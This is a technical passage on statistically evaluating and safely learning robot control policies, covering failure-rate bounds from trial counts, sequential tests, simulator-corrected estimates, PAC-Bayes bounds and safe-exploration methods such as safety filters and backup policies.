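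The engineer could try to use the largest past overestimate, rather than the average, as a high-confidence limit on the model's overestimate for a new policy. If the new policy were a random draw from the same population as n policies with known errors, the probability of exceeding that limit would be at most 1/(n + 1). Six policies can therefore support a confidence level of only 86 percent, and 95 percent requires at least 19. DreamTrue's 24 combinations exceed that number, but they share four policies and three tasks, so they are not independent draws. A policy chosen because it scored best in the model is not a random draw either, since choosing this way favours policies that the model overestimates.

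## Testing on the real robot, with simulation to save trials

The engineer can avoid importance weights and learned models by running the new gait on the robot and counting the falls. Every attempt then comes from the policy she wants to judge, so the new gait can be deterministic, and it doesn't matter how the old gait chose its commands. Task length doesn't matter either, because 20 attempts of 500 decisions support the same bound on the failure rate as 20 attempts of ten decisions. However, she needs many attempts when failures have to be rare. A simulator can replace some of them, but only if it predicts which attempts will fail.

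### Counting attempts without a fall

Suppose the gait falls in a share q of its attempts and the attempts are independent. The probability of n attempts without a fall is then (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q that makes this probability 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, none of them a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
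| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

The bound is roughly 3/n, except for very small n. Most robot studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). A policy that succeeded in all of those trials could still fail 7 to 14 percent of the time.

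The numbers in the table are small compared with the 2 million trajectories in the advertising study. At ten seconds each, 299 attempts take 50 minutes of walking and 2,995 take a little over eight hours. But real attempts also wear out equipment and need people to supervise and reset the robot, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*. If a robot arm needs two minutes per attempt, including the reset, 2,995 attempts take 100 hours. A walking robot may also need a support rig for every attempt, since nobody has yet shown that its new gait is safe.

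To have a good chance of passing, a gait must fall much less often than the limit allows. If the limit is 1 percent, a gait that falls in 0.5 percent of its attempts has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 attempts without a fall, and one that falls in 0.1 percent has a 74 percent chance. The engineer can instead plan 473 attempts and allow one fall, but she has to choose the plan before she starts. If she restarts the count after every fall, any gait that can complete an attempt without falling will eventually complete 299 in a row. A gait that falls in 1 percent of its attempts would do so after about 1,900 attempts on average.

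### When failures must be extremely rare

For robots near people, a failure rate of one in a thousand may be far too high. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, considered a car that plans ten seconds ahead and has a 0.001 probability of a safety violation in each ten-second period, which would mean a violation about every three hours. Almost all the methods they reviewed worked with probabilities of 0.001 or more. They estimated from US accident statistics that human drivers achieve less than 10⁻⁷, and argued that safety-critical robots need a probability below 10⁻⁸.

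They call this probability δ, but it is a failure rate, not the probability that a guarantee is wrong. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1 percent takes 299 attempts if the guarantee may be wrong with probability 0.05, and 1,833 if that probability is lowered to 10⁻⁸. Keeping the probability at 0.05 and lowering the failure limit to 10⁻⁸ instead takes about 300 million attempts. For a car, that means 300 million ten-second periods without a violation, or 95 years of continuous driving.

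Cheng and colleagues asked whether a car could instead predict other drivers well enough to avoid them. They used drone recordings of German highways and made the problem easier than it would be in practice by testing on situations that also appeared in the training data and giving the models each driver's target lane in advance. Even so, models that assumed normally distributed errors were accurate only for probabilities of about 0.01 or more. Combining several normal distributions did not help with rarer events.

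They also tried drawing a boundary around the observed paths so that a chosen share lay inside, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. With this method, accurately predicting events ten times rarer took ten times as much data. If that trend holds down to a probability of 10⁻⁸, the method would require trillions of kilometres of driving, compared with about 5 trillion driven in the whole United States in 2018. The exact figure is uncertain because it lies so far beyond the data, but a lower bound from learning theory supports the same proportion.

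The argument is convincing for cars in traffic, but much less so for slower or enclosed robots. When a small walking robot falls over in a laboratory, somebody usually has to pick it up and perhaps repair a joint, so a limit of 1 percent could be sufficient. For a larger arm behind a fence, the learned policy does not have to provide all the safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arm moves where it should not in one ten-second period out of 1,000, that a person is within reach in one period out of 10,000, and that one contact in ten causes an injury. If these events are independent, the probability of an injury in any period is 10⁻⁸, although the policy's own failure probability is 10⁻³.

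The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the arm misbehaves independently of whether someone is within reach. People may open the gate because the arm has dropped something or jammed, so they are more likely to be within reach when it misbehaves. Cheng and colleagues similarly note that engineers can reach very low failure rates by combining independent safety systems. They consider independence a fair assumption for sensor errors but not for predictions of human behaviour.

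### Exact bounds when some attempts fail

When some attempts fail, the engineer can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the success rate at which she would have had only a 5 percent chance of seeing at least as many successes as she did. The bound uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation, so it is valid even for ten attempts.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is usually a little too cautious because the number of successes is always whole, so no bound based on that number alone can err exactly 5 percent of the time for every true success rate. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) recommend an established but rarely used bound that removes this excess caution by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the number of successes before calculating the bound. Among all bounds with the same confidence, it falls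 short of the true success rate by the smallest amount on average.

This has a strange consequence for safety tests. After 20 successes in 20 attempts, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the success rate is 0.861. The randomised bound is

(0.05 / (1 − U))^(1/20)

which is 0.891 when U is 0.5. But when U is above 0.95, the bound is 1. One time in twenty, the engineer would therefore report that a gait with 20 successes never fails. The 95 percent guarantee still holds, because it permits this share of errors, but few people would want to rely on such a report. She could also be tempted to draw another random number if she disliked the first. The older bound seems the better choice for approving a robot, even though it needs slightly more attempts.

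Vincent and colleagues tested a policy that controls a real robot arm to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With unfamiliar objects on the table, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts (76 percent), which gave a 95 percent confidence lower bound of 64.1 percent on its true success rate. They calculated that, with 50 attempts, their bound falls short of the true rate by at most 11.8 percentage points on average, whatever that rate is.

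They also bound the whole distribution of a continuous score, which helps when a good average could hide many bad attempts. The engineer adds a fixed margin to the observed share of attempts at or below each score. The standard formula for this margin is √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), or 17 percentage points for 50 attempts, and their exact version is slightly smaller. With so few attempts, she could not show that very bad scores are rare, only that they are not common.

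### Stopping a test early

All these bounds require her to fix the number of attempts in advance. A sequential test lets her check the results as they arrive and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Each check has to be stricter than a single test at the end would be, because every check is another opportunity to be misled by chance.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test, called STEP, for deciding which of two policies succeeds more often. The engineer chooses a maximum number of attempts and a permitted error rate. Before the experiment, STEP calculates which combinations of the two policies' successes would justify stopping after each attempt. It includes as many combinations as it can while keeping the probability of wrongly declaring the new policy better within a limit that rises evenly with each attempt.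 With an error rate of 0.05 and a maximum of 50 attempts, the limit rises by 0.001 per attempt. When Snyder and colleagues repeatedly applied an ordinary fixed-size test to simulated results, its error rate exceeded the permitted level.

| Comparison | Success rates | Attempts per policy before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up a spill, familiar or unfamiliar objects | 80% and 28% | 8 to 13 |
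| Folding a towel, long or short training | 92% and 56% | 19 to 23 |
| Placing a carrot on a plate, two different policies | 76% and 68% | undecided after 100 |

The first two comparisons had 50 recorded attempts per policy, so more than half of them were unnecessary. The range in each row comes from varying the maximum number of attempts between 50 and 500. The carrot comparison shows how hard it is to distinguish similar policies. The researchers estimated that a confident decision would require a limit of about 500 attempts if the observed success rates were the true ones. STEP needed up to 32 percent fewer attempts than earlier sequential tests.

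STEP uses only success and failure, so a policy that completes 90 percent of a task counts the same as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential comparison to partial scores with a method called N-SCORE. It works like a series of bets. The engineer starts with a stake of 1 and, after each pair of attempts, multiplies it by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

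where scores lie between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as it does.

In evaluations that included more than 4,500 recorded attempts on real robots, this approach needed up to 70 percent fewer attempts than fixed-size tests and up to 50 percent fewer than sequential tests of success alone. The saving is useful for development, but the average score can be misleading for safety decisions, because a robot can score better on average and still fall more often.

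The same kind of bet can test a single gait against a 1 percent failure limit. Suppose the engineer multiplies her stake by 1.005 after each attempt without a fall and by 0.505 after each fall. If the true failure rate is exactly 1 percent, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.99 × 1.005 + 0.01 × 0.505 = 1. If the rate is higher, the stake shrinks on average. With no falls, the stake reaches 20 after 601 attempts. Each fall adds about 137 attempts. She needs more attempts than the original 299, but she can continue after a fall and check the results as often as she likes.

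A sequential test that keeps the same 1 percent limit and 95 percent confidence, without using randomness, cannot approve a gait before 299 clean attempts. With fewer, a gait that falls in 1 percent of its attempts would pass more than 5 percent of the time. Sequential testing does save the engineer time on bad gaits. If her plan permits no falls, she can stop at the first one, which takes ten attempts on average for a gait that falls 10 percent of the time.

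### Correcting a simulator with paired attempts

Badithela and colleagues used simulation to reduce the number of real attempts needed to estimate a single policy's average score. Their method, SureSim, applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining many cheap predictions with a few true measurements. It works as follows:

1. Draw n + N environments from the distribution of interest, each with, for example, an object and its starting position.
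2. Reproduce all of them in the simulator and run the policy there.
3. Choose n of them at random and run the policy in those on the real robot as well.
4. Average all the simulated scores, then add the average difference between the real and simulated scores in the n pairs.

Write Y for a real score and f for the simulated score in the same environment. The estimate is

(average of f over all n + N environments) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs)

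The second term corrects the simulator's bias. If simulated scores are too high by 0.1 on average, the differences average −0.1 and cancel the error. The doubly robust estimate has a similar correction, but this one needs no importance weights because the real attempts use the policy being evaluated.

In one experiment, the real scores averaged 0.246, the simulated scores in the same environments 0.188, and the simulated scores in the additional environments 0.174. The average over all the simulations was about 0.175, and adding the correction of 0.058 gives an estimate of 0.233.

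SureSim computes a confidence interval by rewriting the estimate as an average of n + N values. An environment that was only simulated contributes f, while one with a real attempt contributes f + (Y − f) × (n + N)/n. The method tests every possible average by betting against it, much as N-SCORE bets against the claim that a new policy is no better. It rejects a possible average when the stake becomes large enough, and the remaining ones form the interval. The interval has the stated confidence for any number of attempts if the scores are bounded and the environments are independent draws from one distribution.

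This guarantee holds however bad the simulator is, though a bad simulator makes the interval wide. Adding separate intervals for the simulated average and the correction also gave a valid interval, but it needed many more simulations to become equally narrow.

### Two policies picking up kitchen objects

The experiments used a Franka Panda arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. A commercial tool built a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. For the additional simulations, Badithela and colleagues used up to about 2,100 virtual objects from a public collection. Each attempt on the real robot scored 0 if the arm did not grasp the object, 1 if it completed the task, and a value in between for partial success.

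They evaluated two policies. The first was a diffusion policy, a neural network that generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. It had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on other objects. The second was π₀, a general-purpose robot model that they trained further with 40 demonstrations for each of seven objects. Each experiment used 60 pairs and 90 percent confidence intervals.

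| Policy | Average real score | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of Y | Variance of Y − f | Real attempts saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the diffusion policy, 700 additional simulations reduced the average width of the interval from 0.187 to 0.160. To get the narrower interval from real attempts alone, the researchers would have needed at least a quarter more data. The 60 pairs required 300 real attempts, because each real score was the average of five attempts with the same object. Each paired simulated score was the average of 100 simulations. Badithela and colleagues explained that a single real attempt with this policy would probably correlate poorly with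 a single simulated one, because the policy's movements are partly random.

The third row of the table excludes the difficult fourth starting position, and π₀ almost always succeeded from the others. The few imperfect scores on the robot were almost unrelated to the simulated scores, so subtracting the simulated scores only added noise. No version of SureSim gave a narrower interval than the real attempts alone. This case matters most for safety because an engineer who is about to approve a robot should be in the same situation, with few failures left and each of them hard to predict.

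The guarantee also requires all the environments to come from one distribution, so that the correction measured on the toy kitchen items applies to the rest, but the additional virtual objects came from a different collection than the real ones. In the π₀ experiment with four positions, the simulated scores averaged 0.820 for the paired objects and 0.772 for the additional ones. The difference could be due to chance, but it moves the estimate from the real average of 0.825 down to 0.778. Badithela and colleagues acknowledged that ideally they would have drawn both groups from one large set of real objects with matching models. They did check the intervals by treating one simulator setting as "real" and another as the simulation, where they had enough data to know the true average fairly well.

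### How closely simulation must follow reality

Even with unlimited simulations, the width of the interval depends on how much the differences Y − f vary. Their variance is

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2ρ × √(Var(Y) × Var(f))

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores in the same environment. If both have variance σ², this becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ). Using real attempts alone, the variance is σ². The simulator therefore helps only if 2(1 − ρ) is less than 1, which requires ρ to be above 0.5.

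With many real attempts and unlimited simulations, the share of real attempts still needed approaches the variance of Y − f divided by the variance of Y. This ratio is 52 percent for the diffusion policy and 65 percent for π₀ with four positions, so the savings could have reached 48 and 35 percent. The actual savings were smaller mainly because an interval that is valid for 60 pairs must allow for extreme values. With 700 additional simulations, the method multiplies each real-minus-simulated difference by nearly 13, which greatly widens the range of possible values.

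The condition is hard to meet when failures are rare. Suppose a gait falls in 1 percent of its attempts, both on the real robot and in simulation. A correlation above 0.5 then requires the simulated robot to fall in just over half of the environments where the real one falls. A simulator that has exactly the right failure rate but produces falls in the wrong environments would nearly double the variance. The engineer would also struggle to tell which kind of simulator she has, because she would expect only about three falls in 299 real attempts.

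She can make better use of a weak simulator by scaling its scores, replacing f with λf everywhere in the estimate. If the variances are equal, the best choice is λ = ρ, which makes the variance of the difference σ²(1 − ρ²). This is smaller than σ² for any nonzero correlation. A correlation of 0.5 would save up to 25 percent of the real attempts instead of none, and one of 0.3 up to 9 percent. But she must choose λ using separate data, such as a pilot study, rather than the paired results that go into the interval. Badithela and colleagues tested an existing control-variate method that relies on the correlation in the data and a variance estimate from the pairs. In their simulation-to-simulation test, its intervals could become less reliable as the number of simulations grew.

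For the same reason, she cannot calculate one interval with the simulator and another without it, then report the narrower one at full confidence. One version of SureSim assigns three quarters of the permitted error rate to the interval with simulation and one quarter to the interval from real attempts alone. This protects her against a useless simulator, but it makes each interval slightly wider.

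### Why a correct ranking does not save trials

Simulators can look much better when researchers compare whole policies. Badithela and colleagues describe SIMPLER as a set of simulated test environments whose designers measured the real robot's dynamics and edited the simulated images to look like the real scene. Its rankings of policies that take camera images and written instructions matched their rankings on real robots. Like offline ranking, it can therefore help researchers choose which policies to test, but SureSim needs a different kind of agreement between simulated and real results.

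Suppose four policies succeed in 10, 40, 70 and 90 percent of attempts, both in reality and in simulation, so the correlation across policies is 1. The policy that succeeds 40 percent of the time might still succeed on the robot when the cup is on the left and in simulation when the cup is on the right, or its successes in the two might be unrelated. If they are unrelated, the variance of a real score is 0.24 and the variance of the difference between real and simulated scores is 0.48, so an engineer using SureSim would need about twice as many real attempts as without the simulator.

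A simulator whose average is exactly right for four earlier policies is not guaranteed to be right for the new one, so adding noise to it is not necessarily wasteful. SureSim relies only on the new policy's paired attempts, which can show that the simulator is accurate only if the real and simulated results agree environment by environment.

### Correcting synthetic data without running the new policy

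SureSim requires the robot to run the new policy. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tries to correct synthetic data using only a log from an old policy. Standard prediction-powered inference predicts outcomes for real cases, whereas *PERRY* has to generate the cases too, using a learned model to produce both the synthetic trajectories and their returns.

One of their two methods combines prediction-powered inference with the doubly robust approach to estimate a policy's average return over all starting states. The other, CP-Gen, gives an interval for the return from a single starting state. It trains a generative model on half the log, pairs the model's synthetic trajectories with real ones, and measures how much the returns in each pair differ. It then reweights those differences to account for the change of policy and adds the resulting range to the model's estimate.

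The researchers tested the methods on simulated inventory, robot control and medical treatment, and on real hospital records, and reported intervals that contained the true values. The methods' guarantees are weaker than SureSim's because they hold either as the amount of data grows without limit or up to a small error. The methods also depend on knowing how the old policy chose its actions, so they have the same problem with deterministic policies and long tasks.

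CP-Gen also handles rare failures poorly, because its range describes the differences for individual trajectories rather than their average. Suppose a real gait falls in 1 percent of attempts and the simulated one never does. Then 99 percent of the differences are zero, so with plenty of data a range that covers 95 percent of them can shrink to zero, which leads to an estimate that the gait never falls. An engineer who can run the new gait safely, perhaps on a support rig, would get much stronger evidence from SureSim or from counting the falls.

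### Bounds for environments the robot has never seen

The tests so far judge a policy after training. PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", come from the training itself and limit the failure rate in new environments. The engineer first chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies, without looking at the training environments. Training on N environments then produces another distribution, P, and the robot draws a policy from P whenever it starts a task. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every possible P:

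failure rate in new environments ≤ failure rate in training environments + √([KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N)

KL, the same divergence as in the limit on model bias, here measures how far training has moved the distribution of policies. A large value loosens the bound, because training could have fitted the particular environments very closely. The inequality holds for every P at once, so the engineer can train on all her environments and needs no separate test set.

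With 1,000 environments, a divergence of 10 and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 9 percentage points. If there were no failures in training, a tighter form of the theorem gives an upper bound of 1.7 percent on the failure rate. Testing on 1,000 fresh environments with no failures would give a bound of 0.3 percent. The engineer gets a weaker guarantee from the training environments, but she doesn't have to set any aside for testing.

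Running a robot through a thousand different rooms or obstacle courses is practical in simulation but rarely on hardware. For a policy trained in simulation, the bound covers new simulated environments but not the sim-to-real gap. A hardware test can reveal a serious gap but usually has too few attempts to confirm the bound. For example, if the bound limits the failure rate to 10 percent and the robot fails in four of 20 real attempts, the observed rate is twice the limit. Yet even with a true failure rate of 10 percent, 13 percent of such tests would show four or more failures.

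### Test conditions and conditions of use

Every method in this section assumes that the test environments come from the same distribution as those in which the robot will work. The ice-pouring policy achieved its 38 successes with no other red object in view. When another red object was in view, it succeeded in only four of 50 attempts, so the lower bound of 64.1 percent, though correct for the original setting, was far too high for the new one.

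It is hard to guess which changes will matter. In simulated tests by Vincent and colleagues, one policy became much worse when they made a can lime green and the floor beige, while another still worked well after they made a cube blue. Conditions can also drift during the test, for example when the setting sun changes the lighting between attempts.

A test that includes all the right conditions can still include them in the wrong proportions. In the SureSim experiments, π₀ scored 0.825 on average over four starting positions and 0.983 over the three easier ones. If the four positions were tested equally often, the average at the fourth was about 0.35. A customer who puts objects there 80 percent of the time would see an average of about 0.48 with the same robot and policy.

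More attempts under the test conditions cannot correct for this. The engineer can draw her test environments from records of how people use the robot, but customers may start using it differently. If up to 5 percent of future attempts fall outside the tested distribution, and nothing limits the failure rate there, a tested limit of 1 percent on the failure rate becomes 0.95 × 1 + 5, or about 6 percent. Running 2,995 attempts without a failure, instead of 299, would lower that limit only to 5.1 percent.

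## Learning on the robot without unsafe trials

The engineer has to run an unapproved gait on the real robot to count its falls. A one-time safety test protects the people who use the gait afterwards, but not the robot during the test or the learning before it. If the robot needs 200 attempts to learn a better gait and falls in 30 percent of them, it falls 60 times during learning, even if it then passes the test without falling.

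Approving every change using only data logged from the old gait would avoid most falls, but on a long task that data is enough to approve only tiny changes. In safe exploration, the robot instead collects new data while the algorithm keeps the probability of violating a safety constraint below a set limit. The robot has to start from behaviour already known to be safe, and the algorithm predicts which untried behaviour is also safe. That prediction always depends on an assumption about how abruptly the robot's response can change.

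### Tuning a few settings

Safe Bayesian optimisation suits a controller with a few adjustable numbers, such as the length of each stride. It works as follows:

1. Run the controller with a setting known to be safe, and measure its performance and its safety margin.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements. This statistical model predicts a value and a standard deviation for every untried setting, on the assumption that similar settings give similar results.
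3. For each setting, subtract β standard deviations from the predicted margin to get a lower confidence bound.
4. Discard every setting whose bound fails the safety constraint. From the rest, try one that might perform better or might show that more settings are safe.
5. Add the result to the data and return to step 2.

Suppose the robot falls if its trunk tilts too far, and the engineer records how many degrees were left at the worst moment of each attempt. At the old stride of 4 centimetres, 6 degrees were left. Before seeing any data, her Gaussian process predicts a margin of 0 for every stride, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. It gives margins a correlation of 0.88 if the strides are one centimetre apart and 0.61 if they are two apart. With β = 2 and no measurement noise, the predictions are:

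| Stride considered | Strides already tried | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 4 cm | 5.3° | 1.9° | 1.5° | Yes |
| 6 cm | 4 cm | 3.6° | 3.2° | −2.7° | No |
| 6 cm | 4 cm and 5 cm | 3.2° | 1.2° | 0.8° | Yes |

The robot can't go straight to 6 centimetres, but it can try that height after an attempt at 5 centimetres if that attempt leaves a margin of 5 degrees (the value used for the last row).

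A guarantee usually needs a larger β than 2, because the bound has to hold for every setting and after every attempt at once. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a bound of this kind. For a single measured quantity f, with prediction μₙ and standard deviation σₙ after n measurements, it reads:

|f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ βₙσₙ(x), where βₙ = B + √(2(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

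With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every setting x and every n. The engineer therefore doesn't take a new risk of δ with each attempt, as she would by repeating a one-time test. The number γₙ is the most information that n measurements could give about f. B is an upper limit on how large and how rough f can be, and she has to know this limit before she starts. If B is 2, γₙ is 5 and δ is 0.05, βₙ is about 6.2. After the first attempt, the robot could then try strides of up to 4.5 centimetres, compared with 5.3 for β = 2.

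B expresses the smoothness assumption, which no amount of data can confirm. At a stride of 4.7 centimetres, for example, the legs might resonate with the sway of the trunk and the margin might collapse, but attempts at 4 and 5 centimetres would give no sign of this. A function with such a narrow dip has a large B, so an engineer who allowed for one would get wide bounds and slow progress.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause tried the approach on a real quadrotor in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2016). They started from a poor but safe controller, tuned its parameters automatically, and reported that the procedure was fast and safe. They defined safety as a minimum level of performance. In a second quadrotor study, they separated safety from performance, because an aggressive controller can track its target closely on average and still overshoot or demand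 too much from the motors.

The method does not extend to neural networks. Checking five values of each setting requires 25 combinations for two settings, but about 30 billion for the 15 settings that Hanna and Stone tuned on their walking robot. Old attempts also become less informative as more settings change. In the stride example, a change of 0.2 centimetres leaves a correlation of 0.995 with the old result. If each of a network's 1,000 weights changes by an equally small amount, the correlation drops to 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so the old attempts provide almost no information about the new policy. The method also wastes most of the data by reducing an attempt with 500 decisions to one or two measured numbers.

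### A region the robot can return from

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses each transition separately. It fits a Gaussian process to the robot's dynamics and certifies a region of states from which the current policy always brings the robot back to its goal. The robot can experiment inside that region because it can recover.

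The certificate depends on a Lyapunov function v, which control theorists use to prove stability. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If the policy moves the robot to a lower value of v from every state with v(x) ≤ c, then the robot never leaves those states and eventually reaches the goal.

The true next state is uncertain, so Berkenkamp and colleagues calculate an upper bound u(x) on its value of v, using the Gaussian process's prediction and β standard deviations. They can't check infinitely many states, so they check a grid in which every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point. At each grid point in the region, they require

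u(x) < v(x) − L × τ

The constant L limits how quickly the change in v can vary between neighbouring states. It grows with the sensitivity of the dynamics and of the policy, so a policy that reacts sharply to small changes in posture needs a finer grid.

The algorithm updates the policy and finds the largest c that passes the check. It then picks the most uncertain pair of state and command that would keep the next state inside the region. The robot goes to that state, tries the command, and returns under the current policy. The new measurement reduces the uncertainty, which can enlarge the region.

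The theorem requires limits on how quickly the dynamics and policy can change, a suitable Lyapunov function, an initial policy that is stable near the goal, and an error bound that holds for all states and commands at once. The analysis also assumes the robot can reach any state in the region to take a measurement there.

In the experiment, a simulated pendulum had to balance upright with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum had never fallen. The policy could be a neural network with more than a thousand weights because the Gaussian process modelled the pendulum's response, which depends on only an angle, a speed and a torque.

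Checking the grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 values for each state variable, a pendulum needs 10,000 checks. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables (an angle and a speed for each joint) and needs 10²⁸ checks, which would take about 300 billion years at a billion checks per second. The check doesn't have to run in real time, and Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a finer grid only where necessary, but the number of points still grows very quickly with the number of joints.

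### Limiting the motors

An engineer can also make a robot's mistakes less harmful, for example by limiting its motor torque. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held et al., 2017) applies this idea to a robot arm. The method maximises expected return while keeping expected damage below a set level at every step of learning. It predicts how a new torque limit and a policy update would each affect the damage, so the arm can begin with a low torque limit that rises as its policy improves. In the paper's experiments, performance improved and expected damage stayed below the set level.

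A torque limit works whatever command a neural network issues, so it does not depend on predicting the network's behaviour. It is better suited to an arm that might hit a table than to a walking robot, whose legs collapse with too little torque. However, the constraint limits only average damage, so it can permit a rare but serious accident.

### Checking each command before the robot executes it

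A safety filter leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and intervenes only when a command looks dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) combined such a filter with a backup policy whose only purpose is to keep the robot safe.

The backup policy learns in simulation to keep the expected safety cost low against an opponent. At each decision, the opponent shifts the model's prediction in the most harmful way that the model's error limits allow. This training gives a pessimistic cost for every state. When the main policy proposes a command, the filter finds the closest command after which the pessimistic cost would be at most ξ, a threshold the engineer sets. If the pessimistic cost of the current state is already above ξ, the backup policy takes over.

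The theorem covers the probability that the robot stays in safe states for K decisions in a row. Curi and colleagues limit K because, with unbounded random disturbances, almost any robot eventually leaves its safe states. If the chance of leaving is one in 100,000 per decision, the robot leaves in 0.5 percent of attempts with 500 decisions. At 50 decisions per second, it would have an 83 percent chance of leaving within an hour.

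The theorem assumes a model whose error bounds hold everywhere at once with high probability. It also assumes that the pessimistic cost tends to fall by enough to offset the disturbances while the backup policy is in control. For some combinations of robot and constraint, no such policy exists.

Curi and colleagues tested the filter only in simulation, on an aircraft whose pitch angle had to stay below zero and on a two-legged running robot, Half-Cheetah, whose average speed had to stay below 2. They reported no violations in either experiment over 100 episodes of 1,000 decisions each. All three comparison algorithms violated the constraint on the aircraft. One of them also had no violations on Half-Cheetah, but it earned less reward than the filter did.

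Half-Cheetah is the easier case because it slows down if it does nothing. Releasing the controls does not by itself level an aircraft, so the learned backup policy mattered there. A walking robot in mid-stride is similar because it falls if the power is cut.

In both tasks, a random policy collected the data for the first ten episodes. The policy happened to be safe from those starting conditions, but the theorem does not guarantee this. A humanoid given random commands would probably fall in every episode.

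### Falling back on a cautious policy

An engineer often has a slow, careful policy from a simulator or from earlier data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, used such a policy both as a backup and as a starting point for learning. Their algorithm, SOOPER, keeps a running total of safety cost during each attempt. Before executing a command, it adds two numbers:

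cost so far + pessimistic cost of issuing this command and then following the careful policy

If the cost so far plus the command's pessimistic future cost is below the budget d, the robot executes the command. Otherwise, the careful policy takes over for that decision. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the robot can execute a command with a pessimistic future cost of 3, but not one with a pessimistic future cost of 5.

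The algorithm calculates the pessimistic cost by adding a penalty for the model's uncertainty at every simulated decision, so it doesn't have to search for the worst plausible model. It trains the new policy in the learned model. When a simulated attempt reaches a point where the careful policy would take over, the attempt ends and the new policy receives only the reward that the careful policy could be relied on to earn from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the careful policy where it can safely do better itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration.

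The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every attempt meets the limit on expected cost. It assumes normally distributed disturbances, a calibrated model, a careful policy that is safe in every plausible version of the robot, and known bounds on how abruptly the dynamics, reward and cost can change.

The penalty in the theorem can be very large. For a robot with seven state variables, a discount factor of 0.99, a largest cost of 1 per decision, disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 and β = 2, it comes to about 7,200 per unit of model uncertainty. The backup would then take over at almost any sign of uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues varied the penalty in one simulated task and found, as expected, that larger penalties made the robot comply more reliably but perform worse.

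The theorem also discounts costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at decision 500 counts less than one hundredth as much as a crash at the start, although it does the same damage. Wendl and colleagues measured undiscounted costs in their simulated experiments, which is a stricter test.

The physical robot was a small remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The careful policy came from a physics simulator. In five learning runs, the car roughly doubled that policy's reward while keeping its average cost within the budget. A repeat of the experiment, using a careful policy trained on 25,000 real transitions (about ten minutes of driving), also showed no violation of the constraint.

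The results are encouraging, but they are averages over five runs, so a single attempt could still have exceeded the budget. The constraint also allows the car to touch a tyre gently, because the cost measures collision energy.

### Checking a policy against several models

Vignola and colleagues replaced the uncertainty penalty with a set of complete models. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M models of the robot's dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is low enough in all of them. If one of the models is close enough to the real robot, the policy is safe on the robot too.

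As data arrive, the algorithm trims each version to fit the latest error limits. Each new policy must visit sufficiently uncertain states. When no safe policy can do so, exploration ends, and the algorithm returns the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are safe in every version.

The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, that the policy in every episode meets the limit on expected cost. It assumes normally distributed disturbances, a known B, and an initial policy that is safe for every version of the dynamics that B allows. To be sure that one version is within a distance ζ of the truth, the engineer needs

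M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d × (B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

Here d is the number of state variables, and φ(ζ) grows as a closer match is required. Even if φ(ζ) is zero, a robot with seven state variables and B = 2 needs about 3.6 million versions for δ = 0.05.

Long tasks make this worse. Because no version matches the robot exactly, the algorithm lowers the permitted cost by

ζ × √d × T² × C / σ

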